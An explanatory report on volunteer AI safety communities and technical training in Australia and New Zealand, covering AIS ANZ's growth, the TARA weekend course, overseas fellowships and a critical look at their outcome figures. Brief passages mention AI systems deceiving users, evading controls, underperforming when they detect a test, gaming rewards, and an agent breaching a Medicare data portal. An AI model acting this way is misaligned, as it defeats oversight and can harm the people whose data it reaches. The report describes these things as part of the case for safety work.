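# Grassroots AI safety communities and technical training in Australia and New Zealand

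## Background: how people enter AI safety work from Australia and New Zealand

AI safety communities in Australia and New Zealand are small groups of students, engineers and researchers who work, or want to work, on preventing severe harm from advanced AI systems. Volunteers began building them around 2021. The scene includes a regional network (AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, or AIS ANZ), a part-time course (the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, or TARA), a summer fellowship and a shared office in Sydney, university student groups, the EAGxAustralasia conference, and a community in Christchurch. Most of the advanced training and many of the jobs are in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, so much of the local groups' work is helping people go there or find ways to train and work without moving.

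### What the work consists of

AI safety includes technical research, policy, and the community building that brings people to both. The central technical problem is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict how the systems will act. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, points to experiments in which AI systems deceived users, avoided controls placed on them, or detected a test and underperformed on it.

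Much of the daily work resembles ordinary software engineering. Some people write evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Others work on interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model reaches an answer by studying its internal numbers. The projects that participants chose at the end of the 2025 pilot of TARA give a fair idea of the entry level. Several added tests to Inspect Evals, a shared library of evaluations. One participant used linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to a model's internal activity, to remove knowledge of bioweapons from language models. There is also plenty of work away from the code. MATS, a research programme described below, has separate tracks for policy and governance, forecasting, computer security, biosecurity and founding new organisations.

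People disagree about what counts as AI safety work, and a new government body has intensified that disagreement in Australia. In November 2025, ministers Ayres and Charlton (2025) announced the Australian AI Safety Institute (the Australian AISI) in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. The institute is a unit of the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources that tests AI models, supports regulators and takes part in international work on AI governance. Its general manager, Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, started in May 2026 (ABC News, 2026).

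ABC News reported that some experts want the institute to focus on the most advanced models and what they might do in future, while others want it to deal with harms that already occur, such as discrimination, privacy breaches and scams. Conroy has said she plans to do both. The grassroots groups lean towards future and extreme risks. AI Safety Australia and New Zealand addresses its group page to people "interested in preventing existential risk from AI", meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Someone who trained with such a group may therefore find that a local job with "responsible AI" in its title involves rather different questions.

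### The usual route

People from outside the field tend to take an introductory reading course, then technical training, then a mentored research programme before looking for a job. This order is not required, and someone with a research degree may skip a stage.

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs the introductory courses that people in the field most often mention. The courses are discussion-based and teach many people the main concepts, but they include little engineering practice.

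ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that teaches machine-learning engineering with a focus on AI safety. Its ninth run was scheduled for 5 October to 6 November 2026, with an optional first week of revision on neural networks. Its alumni have gone on to research programmes and to engineering jobs at Apollo Research and METR, which test advanced models, and at the British government's AI Security Institute.

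MATS is a 12-week research fellowship, based mainly in Berkeley and London, in which each fellow works under a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Redwood Research. MATS reported 631 alumni in its call for the January 2027 cohort. Similar programmes in London include the 13-week LASR Labs and Pivotal Research's nine-week fellowship.

Ruben Castaing and Nelson Gardner-Challis, who wrote the report on TARA's pilot, think this route has too few places to learn the engineering between studying the concepts and doing supervised research. They compare BlueDot's plan to teach 100,000 people over four and a half years with the roughly 450 researchers MATS had supported in three and a half. That works out at about 22,000 people a year learning the concepts and 130 a year doing supervised research. The comparison is between a plan and past results, and Castaing and Gardner-Challis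 were seeking funding for another course when they made it. Still, it seems right that a discussion course leaves most people some way short of being able to run experiments.

Accounts differ on how much experience MATS applicants need. Castaing and Gardner-Challis say applicants must already have substantial hands-on expertise, whereas MATS says it welcomes technical researchers with no machine-learning experience if they reason well and show research potential. The selection process suggests that practice helps. Applicants to the empirical track, which covers experimental work on models, may face a coding assessment of three to five hours, and mentors often then add their own interviews and work tests.

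### Why it is hard from Sydney or Christchurch

In London, ARENA, LASR Labs and Pivotal all run their programmes from the London Initiative for Safe AI, a co-working space where Apollo Research and other organisations also have desks. Participants meet future colleagues, and possibly employers, there. MATS has offices in Berkeley and London and takes remote fellows only by exception. Britain also funds its AISI more heavily than Australia does. Weatherall puts the Australian AISI's budget at A$29.4 million over four years (ABC News reports A$29.9 million) and the British institute's allocation in the 2025 spending review at around A$460 million.

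Several programmes cover travel for people who get a place, which makes its cost less of an obstacle. MATS pays a stipend of US$6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. LASR Labs pays £15,000 towards living expenses, plus flights. ARENA covered food, accommodation and travel for its January 2026 run.

The programmes cannot give participants time away from work, study and family. Full-time employees in both Australia and New Zealand are legally entitled to at least four weeks' paid annual leave. ARENA without its optional week would use a full year's leave, and MATS would use three years' worth. Few employers will hold a position open for an unpaid absence of that length, and participants cannot move a partner's job or a child's school for 12 weeks. Castaing and Gardner-Challis designed TARA for "talented professionals and students" who cannot pause a career or degree or leave their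 families for months.

Programme dates also cause problems for students. Universities in both countries mostly teach from late February or March to June, and again from July to October or November. The MATS cohort that begins on 19 January 2027 ends on 10 April, weeks into first semester, and the LASR Labs dates are almost the same. Programmes that run from June to August, as Pivotal's did in 2026, fit the northern summer break but overlap with second semester in Australia and New Zealand. ARENA's run from 5 January to 6 February 2026 was unusual in fitting a Sydney student's summer break.

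MATS supports applications for the American J-1 exchange visa, and according to the listing *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, London was the fallback for anyone who could not get into the United States. MATS sends its final offers in early to mid-November for a January start, which leaves about ten weeks to arrange a visa, time off work and household matters.

Time differences make remote work less of a solution than it seems. In January, 9 a.m. in London is 8 p.m. in Sydney and 10 p.m. in Christchurch. California is easier to work with, since 1 p.m. in Berkeley is 8 a.m. the next day in Sydney. A Sydney researcher with a Berkeley mentor can share half a working day, though Friday afternoon in Berkeley is Saturday morning in Sydney.

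Local AI safety groups formed partly to make up for all this, and many came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence to do the most good. Effective altruism's local groups already had members and contacts when AI risk became one of the movement's main causes. When TARA needed a room in Melbourne in 2025, the city's effective altruism group introduced the organisers to Bellroy, a company that lent them office space. Overseas programmes, including LASR Labs and Pivotal, also advertise on the movement's online forum.

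### An outline of dates

- **Around 2021.** Volunteers in Australia and New Zealand begin to build AI safety groups. Late in the year MATS takes its first researchers.
- **End of 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and public use of AI products grows quickly.
- **May 2024.** Australia signs the Seoul Declaration, in which countries commit themselves to advancing the science of AI safety. Australia's AI Safety Institute now cites it as part of the background to its international work.
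- **Early 2025.** The Sydney AI Safety Hub, a shared office, is open; the Sydney AI Safety Space later succeeds it. TARA's pilot runs in Sydney and Melbourne from 1 March to 31 May.
- **November 2025.** The government announces the Australian AISI.
- **May 2026.** Conroy starts work, and Australia signs a memorandum with Britain on sharing information and joint research into the testing of AI systems.
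- **July 2026.** Charlton and Conroy both speak at the AI Safety Forum at the University of Sydney.
- **November 2026.** The government announces plans for a separate AI safety regulator, with the Australian AISI to carry out independent assessments of models. This follows an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare data portal in June, which the government did not hear about until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

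The volunteers were several years ahead of the government, and for most of the period no national institute existed to hire the people they trained. Whether the regulator changes that will depend on staffing. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, responded to the November plan by asking who would do the testing: "Where are those people in the plan?"

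### Outputs, outcomes and counterfactual effects

Most figures about these programmes come from the people who run them, often in a report or application that asks a funder for more money. Organisers are usually the only people who keep the records, so their figures can seldom be checked independently. They also tend to choose how to measure success. ARENA, for example, publishes an impact report after each run and judges itself on four criteria of its own. The figures may still be accurate, but each one needs a date and a denominator, and the reader should know which of three quite different things it measures.

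An output is what a programme directly produces, which here means people trained. TARA's pilot had 46 applicants, accepted 21 and saw 19 finish.

The main outcome is whether participants go on to work in AI safety. Shortly after the pilot, one participant had accepted a place on a research programme and three others had part-time AI safety roles. That is four of the 21 people who began the pilot, 19 of whom finished. The count is early, and the part-time roles may or may not lead to further work in the field.

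A programme's counterfactual effect is the number of people working in the field minus the number who would be working in it without the programme. If eight graduates of a course have jobs in AI safety and five would have found such jobs anyway, the outcome is eight and the effect is three. If one of those three took a job that another good candidate would have filled, the field gained only two people.

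Evaluators have to estimate what would have happened without a course, because nobody can observe it. One good method is to choose at random among borderline applicants and follow both those admitted and those rejected. A simpler one is to ask the participants. TARA asked its 19 graduates, who on average put their chances of finishing the ARENA curriculum alone at 41.8%. Taken at face value, this means about eight would have finished without the course and 11 would not. But people who have just enjoyed a course may well underrate what they could have done by themselves. The question was also only about finishing a curriculum, so the answers can't be used to estimate how many more people will end up in AI safety jobs.

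The same caution applies to the most established programmes. MATS says that 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026 are working in AI safety or security, and LASR Labs reports 90% for its previous cohorts. These rates are high, but it is hard to tell how much the programmes contributed to them, because both look for people who already show promise and want to do this work. Some of them would surely have entered the field anyway.

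A further problem with alumni surveys is that respondents may not be representative. A survey of MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025 received 123 replies. The analysis notes that participation was voluntary, that the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni, and that respondents' views on how much MATS had helped them are subjective and were not compared with a control group.

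A graduate who takes a job in London counts as a success in most of these tallies, just like one who takes a job in Melbourne. A programme in Australia or New Zealand can therefore report excellent outcomes while its retention, the share of trained people who go on doing AI safety work while living in the region, is close to zero.

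## AI Safety Australia and New Zealand: the volunteer network and its paid years

AIS ANZ links the region's AI safety groups to one another and to courses, jobs and grants, many of them overseas. TARA and the Sydney AI Safety Hub both began as its projects. Two part-time organisers ran it at first, then one full-time director, and by 2026 a director and a part-time organiser in New Zealand. The full-time director published figures, targets and some of his calculations, so outsiders can check what the network achieved with its funding.

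### The part-time years

Chris Leong and Yanni Kyriacos co-founded the network and together usually spent less than ten hours a week on it. *AI Safety - Australia & New Zealand* (2025), Kyriacos's request for a second year of funding, dates this phase from 2022 to April 2024 in one place and from 2021 to 2023 in another. The network's early group page lists Leong as organiser and local groups in Sydney and Melbourne, and offers a call to anyone who wants to get more involved.

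The two tried more than 15 event formats in those hours, by Kyriacos's count, from casual meetups to "unconferences", where the participants set the programme on the day. They also led at least three runs of AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory reading course, and two campaigns with Good Ancestors, an Australian policy organisation. They held one retreat on a farm and another in a city.

Many of the events were dinners. When Leong travelled to Canberra for an effective altruism conference, he arranged a casual AI safety meetup with two local effective altruism groups and ordered food. Ethan Watkins launched the Melbourne chapter by buying people a meal at a restaurant, where he held up a sign so they could find him. He told people they didn't need experience or plans for a career in the field. AI Safety Melbourne later held presentations, hackathons and sessions for writing submissions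 to government.

At the end of this phase the newsletter had 118 subscribers and the Facebook group had 294 members.

### A full-time director, and what members told him

On 3 May 2024 Kyriacos went full-time on a one-year grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an overseas funder. Leong moved on to other interests but remained an adviser. Kyriacos had spent about a decade in marketing and strategy, at companies including LinkedIn and News Corp, and he ran AIS ANZ somewhat like a marketer, with audiences, channels and a cost per contact.

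He started by researching his own members. According to Kyriacos's later funding request to start TARA, AIS ANZ interviewed and then surveyed 21 people it considered "high-prospect technical talent" in May 2024. They were part of a larger set of about 35 interviews that also included people working on governance. In *If you're an AI Safety movement builder consider asking your members these*, a note for other organisers, Kyriacos recommended asking about a person's background first, then their own difficulties, then the difficulties they thought other people had, and finally possible solutions. An hour was seldom enough to reach the last step.

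Thirty-seven people answered the survey, including 21 on a technical path, presumably the same 21. Respondents rated how much each of 15 barriers had held them back, from 0 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). These are the ten barriers that technical respondents rated highest, with the ratings of the 13 governance respondents beside them.

| Barrier | Technical (21) | Governance (13) |
|---|---|---|
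| Lack of mentorship | 3.30 | 2.62 |
| Lack of local, well-paying jobs | 2.81 | 3.46 |
| Confusion about how much upskilling a job needs | 2.55 | 3.08 |
| Lack of good feedback on work | 2.50 | 1.23 |
| Difficulty making and following a career plan | 2.50 | 2.69 |
| Lack of good local training | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| Difficulty navigating funding | 2.30 | 2.69 |
| Uncertainty about where their skills fit | 2.25 | 2.46 |
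| Lack of strong local networks | 2.15 | 2.54 |
| Lack of collaborators | 2.10 | 1.69 |

A rating of 3 means "moderately", so even the worst barriers were rated moderate on average. The groups are small, and Kyriacos, who warned readers that he was not a statistician, chose whom to approach, so a gap of a few tenths between two rows probably means little. The gap on feedback is wide enough to take more seriously, and it makes sense because people learning to run experiments need someone to review their work.

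An organisation with one employee cannot supply much of what people said they lacked most. It can introduce a member to a mentor, but it cannot produce senior researchers in Brisbane or fund jobs for them to offer. Members gave low ratings to the problems a network can address with few resources. Technical respondents rated the difficulty of keeping up with opportunities at 1.80 and the difficulty of finding career advice at 1.65.

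That could mean AIS ANZ was putting effort into the wrong problems. It could also mean that its newsletter and calls already worked for the people who answered, since they were necessarily people Kyriacos could reach. The second explanation is probably at least partly right, though it doesn't show whether the newsletter and calls worked for people outside the network. Kyriacos designed TARA, the most direct response to the results, to address five of the technical group's top ten barriers.

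Of the 36 people who answered the survey's two questions about mood, 26 said they had felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes while pursuing an AI safety career, and 30 had felt self-doubt or fear of failure at least sometimes. Kyriacos took these answers as a reason to look into shared offices. They are also a reasonable argument for a monthly dinner, whether or not it helps anyone's career.

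### Inform, connect, grow

Kyriacos sorted the network's work into three stages, according to how involved a person already was.

The first stage, "inform", is for people who want to know what is available. AIS ANZ shares local and remote jobs, courses, events and grants through an email newsletter, a LinkedIn page and Facebook groups. It also publishes success stories so that a career in the field looks attainable from Australia or New Zealand.

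For the second stage, "connect", AIS ANZ had monthly meetups in Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra, Brisbane, Auckland and Wellington by March 2025. A volunteer coordinator in each city booked the venue, paid for food and drink, and greeted attendees, and Kyriacos reimbursed the cost. He put average attendance at about ten, half of them newcomers who had mostly come through LinkedIn or email. The Melbourne group met on the last Tuesday of the month, and AI Safety ANZ advertised informal chats about careers and training with "zero expectations of prior knowledge". People outside those cities could join a monthly online networking session or the Facebook chats. The careers conference and the Sydney office were also part of this stage.

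The third stage, "grow", gives individual help to people who are ready to act. In career calls, Kyriacos tried to match each person's skills to openings and leave them with a definite plan. He also helped people apply for grants, introduced them to possible collaborators and advised on new projects. TARA and a newsletter on AI governance both started as volunteer projects under AIS ANZ.

Kyriacos reported about 75 calls in the ten months to March 2025. About 45 were for career advice, 17 concerned volunteering and community matters, and 13 were with possible partner organisations. He averaged roughly one career call a week, which was also his target for the year ahead.

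Kyriacos also did some lobbying on the side. AIS ANZ made submissions to government inquiries and advertised Good Ancestors' online consultation events, two of which drew 23 and 21 people. As a test, he emailed 21 Australian politicians and got meetings with four. Kyriacos said he also asked the Assistant Minister for Defence to write to the minister responsible for AI in favour of an AI safety institute, and that the assistant minister agreed. The government later announced an institute, but no published source connects the meeting to that decision.

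### Did full-time work make the difference?

Kyriacos argued that going from part-time to full-time had multiplied the network's impact and that more staff would multiply it again. These are the counts he based this on, with his targets for the following year.

| | End of part-time phase | May 2024 | Late 2024 | March 2025 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter subscribers | 118 | 118 | 340+ | 454 | 966 |
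| Facebook members | 294 | 478 | 550+ | 700+ | 789 |
| LinkedIn followers | none given | 0 | 110+ | 749 | 2,000 |
| Cities with monthly meetups | none given | none given | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Volunteers | none given | none given | 10 | 12 | none given |

The newsletter nearly quadrupled in under 11 months and the LinkedIn page grew from nothing, but the Facebook group's growth may have slowed after Kyriacos went full-time. If his part-time phase ended with 2023, which is one of the dates he gives, the group gained 184 members in the roughly four months before the change, or 46 a month, and a little over 20 a month afterwards. The dates of the counts are approximate, and he gives identical newsletter figures for two different dates, which suggests that he reused a number. Even so, the Facebook figures fit the simpler explanation that public interest in AI was rising anyway and some of the new members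 would have joined without a paid director.

The meetups support his case better. Running events in six cities on a fixed monthly schedule requires someone to recruit coordinators, reimburse their expenses and replace them when they leave, and two people with ten hours a week had not managed it.

All of these are outputs. A subscriber may never open the newsletter, and a LinkedIn follower has clicked a button once.

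### The 2024 Careers Conference

The inaugural AI Safety Careers Conference was the largest event of the paid year. It had 15 speakers across technical and policy tracks and sold out four and a half weeks early. Kyriacos organised it with a lot of unpaid help, and credited Elliot Teperman and Bridget Loughhead of EA Australia, Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, Leong and several volunteers. He wrote that starting the organisation alone without that support would have been "insane".

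In his late-2024 request for TARA, Kyriacos wrote that 90 people had RSVPd to the conference, and in March 2025 he wrote that more than 55 had attended. If both figures are right, up to 35 people, or nearly two in five of those who had accepted, did not come. Attendance is the better figure for assessing the conference's effects. Because the event had sold out, the empty seats could have gone to people who had missed out.

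Attendees gave the conference a "recommendation score" of 89%. Kyriacos did not say how many of them answered, or whether the score is an average rating or the share who would recommend the conference. Ryan Kidd of MATS, who agreed to fund the whole TARA pilot, wrote that he was impressed by Kyriacos's operations and marketing for the conference. Kidd is well placed to judge, but he disclosed that he was also an invited speaker and an adviser to AIS ANZ.

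### Counting connections

In March 2025 Kyriacos reported that the city meetups had drawn more than 350 different people over nine months and created more than 700 AI safety connections, at $6 or less each. Nobody counted the connections. He had published the method earlier, when there were five cities and eight months of meetups, and it is short enough to follow in full:

1. Five cities, with five newcomers each per month for eight months, make 200 new people.
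2. Each newcomer makes three connections, which gives 600.
3. Forty meetups at $75 for food and drink cost $3,000, and marketing cost $600.
4. Dividing $3,600 by 600 gives $6 per connection.

The cost per connection depends on the assumption that each newcomer makes three connections. It would be $18 if each made one and $3 if each made six. The method also counts a meeting between two newcomers twice. Kyriacos thought the true number of connections was probably higher, because he counted only first meetups and people meet others when they return.

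The March 2025 figures are harder to reconcile, because they add a sixth city and a ninth month but leave total spending at $3,600. Monthly meetups in six cities for nine months would make 54 meetups, and at $75 each the food alone would cost $4,050. Perhaps Auckland started late, or the meetups got cheaper. Ten people at each of 54 meetups would make 540 attendances, and if half were newcomers, that is 270 different people, not the more than 350 reported. The meetups must have averaged more than ten people or drawn a larger share of newcomers. An earlier claim that the meetups were "engaging 50+ community members weekly" almost certainly should have said monthly, since five monthly meetups of ten people make 50 a month.

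None of this makes the meetups poor value. If the figures of 350 participants and $3,600 are right, it cost about $10 to bring each new person together with others interested in AI safety, which is cheap by almost any standard. This estimate uses a headcount, but leaves out the coordinators' unpaid evenings and the director's salary, which was by far the network's largest cost.

Kyriacos similarly suggested that the conference may have led to more than 100 connections if each attendee met at least three new people. Fifty-five people meeting three others each make about 83 pairs, so 100 would require an average of slightly more than three each. The four online networking sessions had 43 attendees in total, and he estimated that they led to between 110 and 215 connections. The upper figure is about what would result if all ten or eleven people in each session met one another.

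The satisfaction scores also lack response counts, both for the conference and for the online sessions, which scored 76%. If half of the 43 people answered, one person changing their answer would move the online score by almost five points.

### Ask the Hiring Manager

Kyriacos stopped one activity, "Ask the Hiring Manager", which dealt directly with employment. In these online question-and-answer sessions, people from the region could talk to someone who was recruiting. The session with LawAI, which researches law and AI, had 14 live attendees and 31 views of its recording. The session with SPAR, a remote programme of mentored research projects, had five live attendees and 58 views of its recording. Kyriacos also reported that the series had helped one candidate reach a paid or unpaid work trial at Sage, another small organisation in the field. Participants' satisfaction was 78%.

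He credited the LawAI session with "contributing to 65+ regional applications". At most 45 people saw it, counting every view of the recording as a different person, so at least 20 applicants heard about the job some other way, perhaps from the newsletter. The session may still have persuaded some people to apply or improved their applications.

Kyriacos ended the series because it took more time than he had. Each session meant finding an employer who was hiring, agreeing on a date across time zones, and advertising it before applications closed, and none of that work carried over to the next one. A monthly meetup gets easier once a volunteer knows the venue. A single employee is therefore under pressure to keep activities that volunteers can repeat and drop those that need the director each time, even when the dropped activities are closer to what members say they lack. The lack of local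 jobs was the highest-rated barrier in the survey overall. The sessions could not create those jobs, but remote employers like SPAR were at least open to people who could not move.

### The job targets

In March 2025 Kyriacos set a target for more than 25% of careers conference attendees to move into AI safety roles within 12 months, and more than 50% within 24. At an event the size of the 2024 conference, that would mean at least 14 people within one year and 28 within two. He also planned to measure job changes six and 12 months after career calls, but had not set a target for these. The numbers of successful grant applications and job moves were still "TBC".

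AIS ANZ does not appear to have published a follow-up on any of these. Twelve months after the 2024 conference was late 2025, and by then Kyriacos had left the network to run TARA. He had warned in the proposal that, as the only employee, he would have to choose between measuring the programmes and delivering them. That is a fair point, though emailing 55 people once a year would not take long. As a result, the most definite employment outcome on record for the paid year, outside TARA, is one candidate's work trial.

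A follow-up would also need to separate people who moved into the field from those already in it. Of the 37 respondents to the 2024 survey, 17 already had an AI safety role. If a conference drew a similar mix, a count of attendees working in AI safety a year later would pass the 25% target even if nobody had changed jobs. Asking attendees at registration whether they already worked in the field would solve this.

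### After the first grant

The LTFF money lasted until May 2025. In March 2025, Kyriacos warned on Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, that the network would become volunteer-only again unless he raised more within two months. He is now founder and director of TARA, which has become a separate programme for the wider Asia-Pacific region. According to the notice for *Getting into AI Safety*, an online talk for which 71 people registered, he previously led AIS ANZ and has done more than 80 career calls over three years at the two organisations.

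By early 2026 Michael Kerrison was director of the network, which now often calls itself AI Safety ANZ. It reported that he had secured a grant from Coefficient Giving, a large American funder, to cover salaries and overheads for 18 months. Emma Humphrey works part-time as community engagement lead for New Zealand, based around a new group in Christchurch. She is the first person the network has paid specifically to organise in New Zealand. With two named staff, it is still a very small organisation for two countries.

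AIS ANZ's events in 2026 have reached beyond people who want research jobs. Early in the year it hosted a careers event with Responsible AI Development, another Australian group, where PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, presented its position. When the federal parliament's new Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence asked for submissions by 14 September, AIS ANZ ran an online panel to explain the committee's 13 questions and help people write to it. The speakers came from Good Ancestors, the Uniting Church, Global Shield, which works on catastrophic risk, and the Gradient Institute, a responsible-AI research organisation. At the Sydney AI Safety Space's *Sydney Watch Party* (2026), 26 people watched the panel.

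Kerrison and Humphrey also organised a national conference in New Zealand, and they have promised to survey its attendees 6 to 12 months later. Among other things, they will ask who has found funding for AI safety work and who has moved from a postgraduate degree into a job in the field.

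## TARA: a part-time course in alignment engineering

TARA, AIS ANZ's first technical course, teaches the engineering side of AI safety research. It is free and meets on Saturdays for 14 weeks. Castaing and Gardner-Challis (2025), who helped run the pilot, described it in *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are*, partly so that people elsewhere could copy the course.

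The course uses ARENA's material, with permission. Kyriacos considered a London-style residential bootcamp, but he estimated that flights and housing would multiply the budget by five to ten. Weekend sessions avoided that cost and suited the people he had in mind, mostly software engineers and postgraduate students.

### Saturdays and weeknights

Sessions in the 2025 pilot ran from 9.30 a.m. to 5 p.m. They began with an hour's lecture on the ideas behind the day's exercises. Participants then did pair programming, in which one person types while the other checks the code and makes suggestions, and the two swap roles as they go. The organisers changed the pairs every week so that participants would work with different people in their city's group.

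Dan Wilhelm, who had designed corporate data science courses, taught both Sydney and Melbourne remotely. The advert for his post, *Apply to be a TA for TARA*, offered A$70 an hour for about ten hours a week, covering the Saturday sessions and weekday questions on Slack. Applicants needed experience of ARENA, MATS or something equivalent, which few people in Australia had. When Kidd agreed to fund the pilot, he counted about 12 Australians among all MATS alumni and noted that Kyriacos had not yet found a good teacher. Because the post was remote, the organisers could hire from anywhere in a workable time zone.

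With one teacher for 21 people, Kyriacos's plan allowed each group of up to six about an hour and a half of the teacher's time per week. For the rest of the day, when a program would not run, pairs had to fix it themselves or ask the people beside them, so a good partner mattered a great deal.

Participants also studied for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes a week outside the sessions during the 11 teaching weeks. Including Saturdays and their lunch breaks, they spent just under 11 hours a week covering roughly what ARENA covers in one day. They must have spent some of the extra time recalling the previous week's work.

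There were exactly 14 Saturdays from 1 March to 31 May 2025, including Easter Saturday, so if the course kept to its dates, participants had no weekend off. To complete it, they had to attend at least ten sessions and present a project. The organisers took a A$150 bond from each person at the start and returned A$165 to those who finished. If both people who dropped out lost their bonds, the organisers collected A$3,150 and returned A$3,135, so the scheme paid for itself. TARA kept a bond in 2026, with waivers for people who could not afford it.

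### What participants learn to do

ARENA's five weeks of full-time work would have taken 25 Saturdays at this pace. The organisers chose 11 weeks of taught material and left the last three for projects.

| Weeks | Topic | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Preparation | Optional study and an online meeting |
| 1–3 | Foundations | Neural networks and how to train them |
| 4–8 | Transformers and interpretability | How language models work, and ways to look inside them |
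| 9–11 | Evaluations | Designing and running tests of models |
| 12–14 | Project | A piece of work of the participant's choice |

A neural network is a series of simple calculations that depend on many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a programmer gives the network an example and measures how wrong its answer is. The program then works out whether increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. After many thousands of repetitions, the answers improve. Optimisation, one of the topics in the first three weeks, is the study of how to make those changes efficiently. Software libraries let programmers do all this in a few lines of code, but someone who has written the steps by hand is more likely to notice when an experiment failed because of a bug rather than a wrong idea.

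The next five weeks covered transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention can add information from earlier pieces to the list for each piece. When the model processes the word "she", for example, it can draw on a name from two sentences earlier. At the end, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text.

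People who have built a small transformer know where it holds information and can start to look for it, which is the work of mechanistic interpretability. This is difficult partly because a single number inside a model rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. The model spreads each idea over many numbers and uses each number for many ideas. The pilot covered one response to this, the sparse autoencoder. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Researchers hope that each item will match something people can name, such as a place or a tone of voice. They can then strengthen or weaken an item and see whether the model's output changes as expected.

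Week 8 was on OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of previous moves. Although it was trained only on moves, its internal activations represent which pieces are on which squares, and the exercises cover how to find and test that representation. Each week the organisers asked participants how confident they were that they could explain the key ideas to a newcomer. Most answers were between moderately and very confident, and confidence was lowest for OthelloGPT.

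The three weeks on evaluations required less mathematics and more thought about evidence. To test whether a model will mislead a user to finish a task, for example, a researcher has to define misleading behaviour, write enough varied scenarios to measure how often it happens, run the model on them and score the results. The researcher also has to check other explanations, since the model may have misunderstood the instructions, or recognised the test and behaved better than usual. Many AI safety jobs consist largely of this work, and a programmer without a research degree can become useful at it fairly quickly.

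The organisers left out ARENA's chapter on reinforcement learning for lack of time, and several participants asked for it afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. Developers use it to make language models follow instructions and complete long tasks. It also causes safety problems, because a system may find a way to raise its score without doing what its developers wanted.

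Leaving out reinforcement learning was awkward, since Castaing and Gardner-Challis themselves list it among the critical areas that online introductory courses cannot teach hands-on. But an 11-week course could cover less than half of ARENA, and interpretability and evaluations suit a three-week solo project better. The organisers thought a tighter structure could make room for reinforcement learning without lengthening the course, and TARA listed it as a topic when advertising the first round of 2026.

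### Three weeks for a project

Participants had to end the project with a presentation, and the organisers encouraged them to also publish something, such as a blog post or a code repository. Public work is useful because employers and research programmes can look at it, and a certificate from a new course means little to them.

Zac Broeren, a master's student in AI, intervened on the internal activity of a chess-playing model in a project that builds directly on the OthelloGPT week. A linear probe can show that a model's activity contains the position of a piece, but not that the model uses this information to choose a move. To test that, a researcher changes the activity so that the probe's output is a different position, then checks whether the model's moves change to match.

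Others examined how language models plan ahead or wrote an evaluation of metacognition, a model's knowledge of what it does and does not know. One project improved Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring what individual parts of a model respond to.

Three Saturdays provide only 22.5 hours, so a participant who spends the first choosing a question uses a third of the time. The organisers suggested offering ready-made project proposals in future. That would probably produce better results, but participants would get less practice at choosing a question, a skill research programmes also look for.

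### Forty-six applicants

The organisers announced the pilot about seven weeks before it began and planned for 25 places. They received 46 applications and chose 21 people based on their written answers, without interviews. Of those 21, 19 finished the course.

The 90% completion rate beat Kyriacos's target of 80% and is high for a free course held on Saturdays throughout autumn. The A$150 bond may have helped, but it is unlikely to have been software engineers' main reason to keep attending. Having a partner who expected them each week was probably a stronger reason. People willing to promise 14 Saturdays were also an unusually committed group.

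The lack of interviews probably contributed to participants' complaints about their pairs. Some felt held back by a difference in skill, and some partners were not fully engaged. The organisers had expected a mix of experience to help people learn. It can when the stronger partner likes explaining and the weaker one is willing to ask, but a written application doesn't show either of these things or how quickly someone writes code. Castaing and Gardner-Challis proposed adding coding assessments and interviews, and wanted more applicants so that they could be more selective.

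Kidd raised a different concern about selection in his comment on the original proposal. A course that teaches people to build and train models may help some of them get jobs making AI more capable, with no connection to safety. He therefore advised choosing people for their values as well as their technical skill. A free course would probably struggle to judge values reliably, since applicants know which answers the organisers want. A follow-up could at least count the graduates who went into other machine-learning work, but TARA's published results cover only moves into AI safety.

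### What the graduates thought

All 19 people who finished answered the final survey, though it leaves out the two people most likely to have disliked the course.

Graduates gave an average of 9.43 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend TARA. Thirteen were extremely satisfied with how the organisers managed the course and communicated, and the other six were very satisfied. Sixteen were very or extremely satisfied with the help on their projects.

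Of the 19 participants who gave a view on the course's length, seven thought 14 weeks was about right, seven found it a little too long and five a little too short. Castaing and Gardner-Challis took this as a sign that the length was good. That seems fair, but 12 of the 19 would have preferred a different length, and offering reinforcement learning as an optional extra might have suited more of them.

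Castaing and Gardner-Challis acknowledged that they had rushed the preparation week, that participants wanted clearer directions before the start, and that some of ARENA's exercises were not worth the time. Most seriously, they gave graduates resources and informal guidance, but felt they should have directed them towards specific next steps, such as applying to MATS or LASR Labs. They also thought the course needed more contact with working researchers through guest talks and introductions. A course with one remote teacher could do only a little about the lack of mentorship that AIS ANZ's technical members had complained about.

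Estimates of the chance of finishing the ARENA curriculum alone averaged 41.8% but varied widely. Nine of the 19 put their chances at 30% or lower, so the other ten must have averaged at least 52%. The course probably made much more difference to the less confident half. The question was also about the ARENA curriculum, and TARA had taught only about 11 of its 25 days. Anyone who took the question literally was estimating their chances of finishing alone something more than twice as long as what they had just finished with help.

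Fifteen graduates said the course left them more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety, six of them much more. One was less motivated, mainly because the material was difficult, and the other three reported no change. Finding out in 14 weekends that the career doesn't suit you is also a good result, and it costs far less than finding out after moving to London.

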